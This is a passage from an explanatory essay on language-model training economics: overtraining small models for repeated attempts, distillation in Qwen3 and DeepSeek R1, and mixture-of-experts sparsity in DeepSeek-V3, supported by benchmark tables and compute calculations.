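| ARC-Easy | 149M | 6.7 | 0.14% | 611M | 1.6 | 0.07% |

The overtrained model performed better every time. This training budget is enough to train a 37-million-parameter model on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same budget would train a model with about 460 million parameters.

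LAMBADA is the fairest of these comparisons, because the larger model there was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The 901-million-parameter models were trained on only about 5, presumably because the largest model did best on those tasks with a single attempt. They are larger than the 20-token rule recommends, and one attempt uses nearly the whole inference budget, so the gaps in those rows probably overstate the benefit of overtraining.

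To test the formulas, Roberts and colleagues fitted them to only the 85 older models and then predicted the results of the new ones. The first approach was off by 2.8% and the second by 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

They then extrapolated to training budgets of 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest in their experiments. Both approaches give optimal ratios far above 20 tokens per parameter, and the second gives a higher ratio than the first. In a talk, Roberts compared the forecasts with LFM2.5-350M, a 350-million-parameter model that Liquid AI trained on 28 trillion tokens (Snorkel AI, *Train-to-Test (T²) Scaling Laws*, 2026). That is 80,000 tokens per parameter, which Roberts found close to the predicted trend. By the 20-token rule, the same training compute would go into a model of about 22 billion parameters, and each copy would need 63 times as much compute to run.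 The match is evidence that at least one developer has made a similar choice, but not that the choice was the best one.

The supply of text would limit this strategy on large budgets. At 80,000 tokens per parameter, 10^25 FLOP would train a 4.6-billion-parameter model on 365 trillion tokens, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all usable public text. If compute keeps growing while the text stays fixed, the best model gets larger. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates from training runs that repeat their text. For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP, it recommends about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule does, spread over several models that work together. Copies of such a system would be extremely expensive to run.

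### Fine-tuning after a long training run

Developers nearly always fine-tune a model before releasing it, and heavy overtraining can make this harder. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its training, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model had improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the version trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on science questions. Overall, it did no better than a version trained on half as much text.

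Springer and colleagues' explanation is that models become more sensitive to parameter changes as they train longer. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, it did more damage to those that had trained longer. Fine-tuning, which also changes the parameters, did too. At first the gains from extra training outweigh this damage, but past some point they no longer do.

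The OLMo versions came from one training run, so they also differed in their learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. To rule out the learning rate as the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the rate to zero by the end of every run, and the effect remained. They then fine-tuned the 30-million-parameter models on six datasets, choosing the best learning rate for each. Even so, heavy overtraining eventually hurt performance on the new task for two datasets and made the models worse at predicting ordinary text for four.

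The point at which this starts probably depends on model size. OLMo-1B got worse after about 2.5 trillion tokens (roughly 2,500 per parameter), while the 7-billion-parameter version showed no such effect up to 3 trillion (about 430 per parameter). The training method also matters. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) traces the sensitivity to lowering the learning rate during training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a training method that favours less sensitive parameters and delays the damage in 60-million-parameter models, so developers may be able to avoid part of the problem.

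Roberts and colleagues tested the objection on the three science tasks, which come with training questions. They fine-tuned all their models in two ways. One trained the model to predict both question and answer, and the other, supervised fine-tuning, trained it on the answer alone. The best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat, as Springer and colleagues would predict, but stayed far above the ordinary compute-optimal one. After supervised fine-tuning, the best overtrained models still won on all three tasks:

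| Task | Overtrained model | pass@k | Chinchilla-optimal model | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 37M | 2.6% | 901M | 0.38% |
| SciQ | 84M | 66.8% | 347M | 57.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 37M | 8.2% | 455M | 3.4% |

This answers only part of the objection. Springer and colleagues compare a model with the same model trained on less text, while Roberts and colleagues compare it with a larger model that took the same compute to train. Both findings can be true, because a 37-million-parameter model might fine-tune better after 60 billion tokens than after 115 billion, and still beat a model ten times its size when it has ten times as many attempts. Roberts and colleagues tested each model only on the task it was fine-tuned for, so their results don't show how much it forgot about everything else. They also used one moderate learning rate throughout, while Springer and colleagues saw the worst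 damage at high rates.

Fine-tuning can also make a model's attempts too similar. Chen, Raventos and colleagues found in *Rethinking Fine-tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* that training on the usual loss can lower the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. They also found that limiting the model's confidence improves its results in mathematics. A listener at Roberts's talk raised a similar concern about instruction-tuned models. Roberts replied that his team had fine-tuned every model the same way and had not included the choice of method in its calculation.

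### Recognizing the right answer

pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but a user needs to know which one. Tests can do this for a program, and a proof checker can for a formal proof. For an essay or a business plan there may be no reliable check, and 27 attempts are then worth little more than one.

An imperfect check also favours larger models. In the first example, the large model succeeds on 30% of attempts and the small model on 5%. If a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, about 90% of the large model's accepted answers are right, compared with 51% of the small model's, because the small model makes more wrong attempts for every right one. Roberts and colleagues' inference budget excludes checking, which could take more compute than the attempts themselves if the checker is a large model.

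The formula for the inference budget also leaves out the compute used to read the task. The model can read a task once and reuse the result for every attempt, which favours making many attempts, but each attempt needs its own working memory for the text it writes.

I trust the direction of the result more than the recommended ratios. All the models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the questions need only a few words in reply. Roberts and colleagues chose simple questions so that very small models could answer some of them, and they leave tests at larger scale to future work. A small model may be unable to complete a task that takes hours of work, and if p is zero, more attempts won't help.

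### Counting finished tasks

If every task takes k attempts of equal length, each copy finishes 1/k as many tasks in a given time as it would with one attempt per task. Chinchilla's training compute could run about 13,300 copies for a year. With ten attempts per task, those copies would finish as many tasks as 1,330 copies making one attempt per task.

A smaller model can recover part of this loss. In the first example, the small model needs seven attempts to match the large model's 30% chance of success. The same chips can run ten times as many copies of the small model, but most of that increase goes into the extra attempts, so they finish about 1.4 times (10/7) as many tasks at the same success rate.

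The same conversion works for the LAMBADA result. At 10 tokens a second, the training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP would run about 1,100 copies of the 37-million-parameter model for a year, or 89 copies of the 455-million-parameter one. The smaller model makes 27 attempts per question and the larger one 2.2, so either group attempts as many questions as about 41 copies making one attempt each. These figures match because Roberts and colleagues gave every model the same inference budget. The smaller model solves 49.9% of the questions and the larger one 27.3%, so twelve times as many copies yield 1.8 times as many solved tasks.

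After supervised fine-tuning, the gain on SciQ was smaller. Four times as many copies solved only 1.16 times as many questions, because the larger model already solved more than half of them, which left fewer for extra attempts to solve.

Developers can also use extra attempts to reduce training compute. In *FLOP-Efficient Training*, Amer, Dialameh and colleagues stop training early and make up the lost accuracy with more compute per task. The model stays the same size, so a given set of chips runs as many copies as before, but each task takes more chip time. The training run is smaller, so the compute used for it can support fewer copies.

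## Qwen3: small models taught by large ones

A small model can also improve through distillation, in which it trains as a student on the outputs of a larger teacher. The student stays the same size, so a given set of chips runs as many copies of it as before. But if distillation makes the student as capable as a larger model trained without a teacher, the developer can run more copies at that level of ability.

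Alibaba's Qwen3 family is a well-documented example of distillation. It has eight models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, all trained on about 36 trillion tokens in a first stage called pretraining. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four further stages of training for the two main models, including reinforcement learning. The other six learned from those two instead. Of the two teachers, Qwen3-32B uses all its 32 billion parameters for every token, while Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion.

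### Three ways to learn from a teacher

In the simplest method, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them like any other text. If the student gives probability q to the token that the teacher wrote next, its loss on that token is

−log q

The student learns which token the teacher chose, but nothing about the alternatives. A language model actually computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 150,000 of them in Qwen3. In the second method, the student learns to match all these probabilities. If the teacher gives probability p(x) to token x and the student gives it q(x), the loss is

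−Σ p(x) log q(x)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives 90% to "Canberra" and 8% to "Sydney". The written answer would contain only "Canberra". The probabilities also tell the student that "Sydney" is a far more plausible continuation than "Tuesday".

Both methods usually train the student on text it did not write. When the student later makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike any it has trained on, and it makes more mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company that offers a training service, explains that this problem is worst in long answers.

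On-policy distillation avoids the problem by having the student write the answers. The teacher reads each answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The loss is the average, over the tokens x that the student wrote, of

log q(x) − log p(x)

If both models give a token a probability of 50%, it adds nothing to the loss. If the student gives it 50% and the teacher only 1%, it adds log 50, or about 3.9, and training makes the student less likely to write that token in that position. Distillation gives the student a score for every token, while reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer, which doesn't show where the answer went wrong.

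In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small Qwen3 student model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin the wrong lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it follows predictably from what the student has already written.

Alibaba combined the methods by first training its students on the teachers' written answers, then having them write their own and learn to match the teachers' probabilities. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) describes a research experiment of this kind that used 20,000 answers written by the teacher, followed by 50,000 questions that the student answered four times each.

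### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Both runs started from the same version of the model, already trained on the teachers' written answers, and both used only math and programming questions. The last column of the table gives the scores of the released Qwen3-4B, a distilled model half the size.

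| | 8B at the start | 8B after reinforcement learning | 8B after on-policy distillation | Released 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 | – |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 | 54.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 55.9 |

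Distillation took a tenth of the GPU hours and gave higher scores on every test. The 4B model also beats the 8B model trained by reinforcement learning on all the mathematics and programming tests, so at equal ability in those subjects, distillation allows at least twice as many copies on the same chips. The 4B model is clearly worse on science questions. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the 4B model is a finished product and the 8B model comes from an experiment with a limited range of questions.

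Thinking Machines Lab repeated the distillation half of the experiment. It first trained the 8B model on 400,000 questions with answers written by another model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised this to 70% in about 150 training steps. The company estimates by extrapolation that reaching 70% with written answers alone would have taken about 2 million questions and 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure leaves out the compute used to write the answers, and the higher one includes it. The company took its reinforcement learning figures from Alibaba, so the size of the advantage over reinforcement learning still rests on Alibaba's single comparison.

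The saving also depends on having a teacher that has already learned to reason. Qwen3-235B-A22B acquired much of its skill through reinforcement learning, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. Distillation lets the developer do this reinforcement learning once, on the teacher, and pass the results on to smaller models.

### What the teacher costs per token

The 235B teacher has 29 times as many parameters as the 8B student, but only 22 billion of them are active for each token, so it needs 2.75 times as much compute per token.

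In on-policy distillation, the student writes a token, the teacher scores it, and the student trains on it. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token and training it takes about 6N, where N is the number of parameters used, so an 8B student takes 16 billion FLOP to write a token and 48 billion to train on it. The 235B teacher uses 22B parameters per token, so scoring takes 44 billion, for a total of 108 billion. If that teacher were dense and used all its parameters, scoring would take 470 billion and the whole process would need about five times as much compute. The smaller teacher, Qwen3-32B, is dense and takes 64 billion to score a token, so it needs more compute than the 235B teacher but much less memory.

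Alibaba does not say whether its 1,800 GPU hours include the teacher's work. If they don't, adding the teacher's hours, estimated in proportion to FLOP, would raise the total to about 3,000 with the 235B teacher or 3,600 with the 32B one. Either total is no more than about a fifth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning took.

The teacher probably accounts for a smaller share of the training time than of the FLOPs, because it can score a whole answer in a single pass, while the student has to generate that answer one token at a time. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a training step took 868 seconds with one 4B teacher and 1,043 seconds with three scoring models, one of them twice as large. Generating the student's answers took most of the time.

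Since every token gets its own score, a student may not need to finish its answers. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) examines this with pairs of Qwen3 models, including the 235B model as teacher of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. Several research groups now use Qwen3-30B-A3B as a teacher too. It uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it takes less compute per token than the 4B students it teaches.

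### Counting copies with and without the teacher

By the 6ND count, pretraining Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and pretraining the 235B teacher took 4.8 × 10^24. The number of copies a training run can support therefore depends on how much of the teacher's compute one counts as part of the run.

| Compute counted | Training compute (FLOP) | Copies of Qwen3-8B for a year |
|---|---|---|
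| Student only | 1.7 × 10^24 | 342,000 |
| Student and a sixth of the teacher | 2.5 × 10^24 | 499,000 |
| Student and the whole teacher | 6.5 × 10^24 | 1,280,000 |

(The middle row divides the 235B teacher's compute equally among the six students. It ignores the 32B teacher.)

The last row has the most copies only because it includes the most compute. Chips delivering 10^18 FLOP per second run 6.25 million copies in all three cases. Counting the teacher makes sense when estimating what Alibaba's computers could do after training the whole family, but not when estimating how much compute one more small model would take, because the teacher already exists and Alibaba also offers it to users.

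Distillation changed how capable each copy is, but it hardly affects these figures. If the chips performed 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, 1,800 GPU hours would come to 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.15% of the student's pretraining compute. Using reinforcement learning instead would have added about 1.5%. Distillation therefore took about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning would have, but Alibaba still pretrained every student on the full 36 trillion tokens.

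### When a teacher is worth its cost

A developer can also use a teacher during pretraining, which uses much more compute. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple studied this in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. In some experiments they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and amount of training text, and in others they did the reverse.

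Suppose the student has n parameters and trains on d tokens, while the teacher has N parameters and trained on D tokens. The total compute is then approximately

6nd + 2Nd + 6ND

The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's scoring of the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training. If Alibaba had used the 235B teacher throughout the 8B student's pretraining, the three terms would have been 1.7, 1.6 and 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scoring alone would have nearly doubled the compute needed to train the student.

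Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, such as teaching several students, and if the student trains with less than a certain amount of text or compute. That threshold rises with the student's size. With enough text, a student does at least as well by learning from the text directly. A developer that has no teacher and wants only one model should put all its compute into training that model.

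For the 8B student and the 235B teacher, the three terms add up to 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the student in the ordinary way on about 168 trillion tokens. That is more than half of Epoch AI's central estimate of all usable public text. A developer that would run out of text before compute may therefore still prefer distillation, since a teacher helps most when the student has few tokens to learn from.

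Nor is the best teacher always the strongest one. The study's formula for the student's loss has the form

student's loss = T + g × (A/n^a + B/d^b)^c

T is the teacher's loss, and the bracket, whose coefficients are newly fitted, measures how much the student's size and training text limit it. The factor g grows as T falls, because a better teacher's predictions are harder for the student to imitate. At first a better teacher lowers the student's loss, since T falls faster than the second term rises. Once the teacher is too far ahead of what the student could have learned alone, the second term rises faster than T falls, and the student's loss goes up. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

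An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), described the gap in terms of size and looked for a rule giving the best teacher size for each student size. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and amount of training affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A developer should therefore choose the teacher that reaches the desired loss with the least compute per token, which favours overtrained teachers and, by the same reasoning, mixture-of-experts ones.

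These results concern loss in pretraining, and all the students learned from ordinary English web text. They don't rule out a benefit from Alibaba's much shorter distillation at the end of training, which was meant to pass on a way of reasoning. Alibaba also met the first condition easily, because its teachers already existed and it had six students to train.

### Eight models compressed into one

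A teacher can also be a group of smaller models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to get the best model from a fixed amount of text when compute is plentiful. They trained on only 200 million tokens, repeated many times. Their best single model with 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.57. Averaging the predictions of eight such models, trained separately, lowered the loss to 3.32, but running all eight takes eight times as much compute per token.

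They then had the eight models generate new text together and trained a fresh 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of that text and the original. The student reached a loss of 3.36, which kept 83% of the improvement. Chips that could run one copy of the group could instead run eight copies of the student, each with nearly the same loss as the group.

The student did better than the 3.43 that Kim and colleagues estimate for an infinitely large single model trained on the same text. On tests, their best distilled model scored about 7 percentage points higher than a 300-million-parameter model trained in the usual way. A student taught by a single 300-million-parameter model also beat its teacher. The experiment is tiny compared with Qwen3, but it suggests that distillation could partly make up for a shortage of text.

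### Learning from another developer's model

A developer can use someone else's model as the teacher, and then most of the teacher's cost doesn't appear in the developer's own accounts. DeepSeek's R1 shows how much this matters. DeepSeek distilled R1, a reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters, into several of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and estimates R1's own training at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba had pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, half as many as Qwen3. For the student with 14 billion parameters, this gives:

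| Compute counted | Training compute (FLOP) | Copies for a year per training run |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 3.4 × 10^20 | 38 |
| Distillation and Alibaba's pretraining | 1.5 × 10^24 | 171,000 |
| Distillation, pretraining and R1 | 5.5 × 10^24 | 624,000 |

Suppose a developer has enough chips to train R1 in two months. It downloads the Qwen2.5 model and a set of R1's answers, and finishes the distillation in about seven minutes. The same chips can then run 2.8 million copies of the distilled model at 10 tokens a second. Alibaba and DeepSeek had already done more than 99.9% of the computing behind these copies, so an observer who saw only this developer's training would greatly underestimate the computing needed to produce such capable models.

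The spending of a company that followed others is therefore a misleading guide to the cost of training an ability. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly distilling its Claude models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleges that they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely use on their own models.

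Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude. That would be less than 0.3% of Qwen3's pretraining text, but well above the 4 billion that are enough to distil R1. Epoch AI guesses that using a rival's model can reduce the compute a developer needs for broadly similar ability severalfold, though probably not tenfold. As evidence, it cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training method, so Epoch AI treats a factor of six as the upper bound on the saving from distillation in that case.

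The savings can be much larger on a single subject. Epoch AI found that distilling R1 cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on graduate-level science questions and at least a hundredfold on a mathematics test. A developer that reports only results like the mathematics one will make its overall savings look much larger than they are.

### Distilled models in 2026

Distillation is still a standard part of training. Nvidia used on-policy distillation in several subjects to train Nemotron-Cascade 2, according to the title of the model's report, as cited in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026). *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) applies a variant to Google's Gemma 4 E4B, with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 as the teacher.

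Some newer work aims to shorten answers. *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), from LMSYS, a group that develops open-source AI software, describes an experiment with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a successor to the Qwen3 models. The teacher was a version of the same model that reasons more briefly. The student also learned to reason more briefly without losing performance, even though the training included no reward for correct answers. Shorter answers let the same number of copies finish more tasks.

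Other researchers want students to surpass their teachers, as the title of *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) suggests. Students had already done so in a few small experiments. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), students the same size as their teacher began by solving 14.4% of a set of school mathematics problems and ended up above the teacher's 20.5%.

### What students lose

When both models reason before answering, Qwen3-8B scores about as well as its larger teacher on some tests and worse on others.

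| Test | 235B teacher | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| AutoLogi (logic puzzles) | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 98.0 | 97.4 |
| BFCL v3 (use of software tools) | 70.8 | 68.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.1 | 62.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 85.7 | 76.0 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in 44 languages) | 78.7 | 67.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 70.7 | 57.5 |
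| RULER (finding information in 128,000 tokens) | 86.0 | 72.0 |

The same chips can run 2.75 times as many copies of the student. For logic puzzles and ordinary mathematics, nearly all of that increase is a gain in efficiency. For hard programming problems or regional knowledge, the student is noticeably weaker, so the ratio doesn't mean much.

Factual knowledge is hard to distill. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a student trained on a teacher's answers can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. On-policy distillation can only adjust the probabilities of outputs the student already generates, so a student that never produces a certain fact can't learn it this way. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's smaller "mini" models often do worse on tests that require a lot of recall.

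However, most of this loss comes from the student's size. Before distillation, Qwen3-8B was 11 points behind the 235B model on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam, and afterwards it was 5 points behind. A developer can also teach the student facts first by training it on documents, then use distillation to restore its general behaviour, as Thinking Machines Lab recommends for company assistants. Copies with a search tool can look facts up, though they then use more of their compute on reading.

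A second worry is that students do well on familiar tests and poorly on anything else. R1's 14-billion-parameter student scored 97% as high as R1 on a mathematics test but only 83% as high on graduate-level science. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 29% on AIME, compared with R1's 80%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student could match the full range of abilities of a teacher a hundred times its size.

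Alibaba offers some evidence that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve. Distillation raised the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) from 90.0% to 93.3% for 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% for 2025, while reinforcement learning left both figures unchanged. But each year's competition has only 30 problems, so the improvement is one extra problem per year.

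The evidence is weakest for long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools. The 8B student nearly matches its teacher on BFCL, but that test mostly checks whether a model calls tools correctly. On RULER, the student is within half a point of the teacher on texts of 4,000 tokens but falls 14 points behind at 128,000, a length that an agent's record of its own work can easily reach.

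*On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of a paper on the method's failures, says that scoring token by token is surprisingly brittle in long tasks. It also gives the main argument for on-policy training in such tasks, which is that students soon reach situations that are rare or absent in any fixed collection of the teacher's answers. The paper proposes a correction, so the weakness may lie in the current scoring method rather than in learning from a teacher.

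Epoch AI expects developers to need large-scale reinforcement learning in realistic environments as well, because a model has to learn from its own trial and error there. Despite the results for its 8B model, Alibaba also plans to put more compute into reinforcement learning, especially for agents, according to the conclusion of the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

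## DeepSeek-V3: using a fraction of the parameters for each token

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, such as the larger of Alibaba's two Qwen3 teachers, can have many more parameters than a dense model that uses the same compute per token.

DeepSeek-V3 is unusually well documented. DeepSeek released it in December 2024 and lets anyone download its parameters. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek later published a day's figures from the service that runs the model, so we can compare the number of copies expected from the 3D identity with the number that actually ran.

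### How the model routes one token

In each layer of a language model, a feed-forward block comes after the attention step. It processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. In 58 of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced this block with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One shared expert processes every token, and a small component called the router selects eight of the other 256 for each token.

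The token reaches the router as a list u of 7,168 numbers. Each expert i has its own list e_i of the same length, learned in training, and the router uses it to compute a score:

s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i)

The product u · e_i is large when the two lists are similar, and the sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The router selects the eight experts with the highest scores and divides each score by the sum of the eight, which gives weights g_i that add up to 1. The layer then produces

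u + shared(u) + Σ g_i × expert_i(u)

where the sum runs over the eight chosen experts. The other 248 do no work for this token. In the next layer the token meets a new router and another 256 experts.

Each expert has about 44 million parameters. Besides the shared experts, the 58 layers contain 14,848 experts, which together have about 654 billion parameters, or 97% of the model's total. Each token uses only 464 of these experts.

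Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The rest then learn little, and the other chips have to wait for those that hold the popular experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty can make the model worse by pushing the router away from the most suitable experts. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias b_i, and the router chooses the eight experts with the highest s_i + b_i. After every training step, DeepSeek slightly lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. An overused expert with a score of 0.80 and a bias of −0.05 would lose its place to an expert with a score of 0.77 and no bias. The bias affects only the choice of experts, and the weights g_i still come from the original scores. DeepSeek also keeps a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single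 text.

### Why copies per training run stay the same

DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token. By the 3D identity, this doesn't change the number of copies its training run can support, because sparsity reduces the compute needed for training and for running the model by the same factor. DeepSeek-V3's training compute would run it for 44.4 trillion tokens, which is enough for 141,000 copies for a year at 10 tokens a second each. A dense model with all 671 billion parameters active, trained on the same text, would have taken 18 times as much compute to train, and this larger budget would also run 141,000 copies of that model.

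Using a fraction of the parameters for each token changes the number of copies that a given set of chips can run. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, tested this at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, by training an MoE model, Ling-mini-beta, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same 1 trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters, of which only 0.85 billion are active. It reached a slightly lower loss than the dense model and did slightly better on a range of tests.

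| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Copies for a year per training run | Copies on chips delivering 10^18 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta | 0.85 billion | 1 trillion | 5.1 × 10^21 | 9,500 | 59,000,000 |
| Ant Group's dense model | 6.1 billion | 1 trillion | 3.7 × 10^22 | 9,500 | 8,200,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 141,000 | 1,350,000 |
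| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 148,000 | 120,000 |

The same chips have enough arithmetic speed to run seven times as many copies of Ling-mini-beta as of the equally capable dense model, but each model's training run supports the same number of copies.

DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B show the same pattern at a much larger scale. In DeepSeek's own tests of the models before fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.1% on MMLU and the Llama model scored 84.4%. The two training runs support nearly the same number of copies, but each copy of DeepSeek-V3 takes about an eleventh of the compute. This comparison is less controlled than Ant Group's because the two companies trained on different text and used different methods, so sparsity may not account for the whole elevenfold difference.

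Training DeepSeek-V3 also took about one-eleventh as many GPU hours as training the Llama model. InfoQ (2025) quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who gave the figures as 2.788 million and 30.84 million. Dividing each run's FLOP by its GPU hours gives almost the same speed per chip, about 3.4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second for Meta and 3.3 × 10^14 for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit precision, which these chips handle twice as fast as the 16-bit precision Meta used. DeepSeek's run therefore achieved a smaller share of the chips' peak speed, and the lower precision made up for the difference.

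The number of copies per training run goes up only if the developer spends the saved compute on training with more text. With the compute used to train the 6.1-billion-parameter model, Ant Group could have trained Ling-mini-beta on 7.2 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion. That run would support 68,000 copies for a year, and each copy would be better.

The supply of text would limit how many tokens the largest models could train on. If DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-V3 with the compute for a dense 671-billion-parameter model, it would have needed 268 trillion tokens, nearly all of the 300 trillion tokens of usable public text that Epoch AI estimates exist.

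### How much sparsity saves at equal quality

Tian and colleagues define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach it. If both models train on the same number of tokens, this equals the ratio of their compute per token, which is also the gain in copies per unit of compute at equal loss.

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to find out what determines leverage. The main factor is the share of experts active for each token, and leverage rises steadily as this share falls. It also rises with the training budget. For a budget of 10^22 FLOP and 3.1% of experts active, their formula predicts a leverage of more than 7, which they tested with Ling-mini-beta. The size of the experts matters less. They measure it by granularity, which is twice the width of the model divided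 by the width of one expert, and find that values between 8 and 12 work best. DeepSeek-V3's granularity is 7, just below this range.

Earlier designs had lower leverage. Tian and colleagues cite DeepSeekMoE, a model from early 2024 with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. It performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters, which is 2.5 times its own active count.

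Several other studies have also found that sparser models do better. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models at Apple with 0% to 98% of the experts inactive, on budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. At every budget, the best sparse model had more total parameters, fewer active parameters and a lower loss than the best dense one. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds the same on new training runs at five budgets. Researchers at Tencent ran 446 experiments for *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and found that the best share of active parameters falls as the total number of parameters grows.

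In 2022, Clark and colleagues had instead concluded that MoE models lose their advantage as they get larger. According to Abnar and colleagues, later work attributed part of this loss to the experiment's design, which gave every model the same amount of text. The advantage did not shrink when larger models could train for longer.

In all these comparisons, the sparse model could have more total parameters than the dense one. A harder test is to hold memory fixed. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained one dense and two MoE models, each with 1.1 billion total parameters and the same training compute. The MoE models choose one expert out of two or out of four for each token. Both reached a lower loss than the dense model while using 36% and 61% less compute per token, respectively. Because training compute was equal, this saving went into training on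 more text, about 1.6 and 2.6 times as much. The training run and the chips can therefore each support about 1.6 or 2.6 times as many copies, with no increase in the memory for parameters.

This works only up to a point, because at a fixed total size, a sparser model has fewer active parameters and eventually does too little computing per token. For models with up to about 500 million total parameters, Abnar and colleagues found that a dense design was best at most of their training budgets.

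### The best number of tokens per active parameter

Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter applies to dense models. A sparse model does best with fewer active parameters and more text, so its ratio of tokens to active parameters is higher. The table shows the compute-optimal ratios from two studies. The figures for Tian and colleagues come from their fitted formulas, assuming training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

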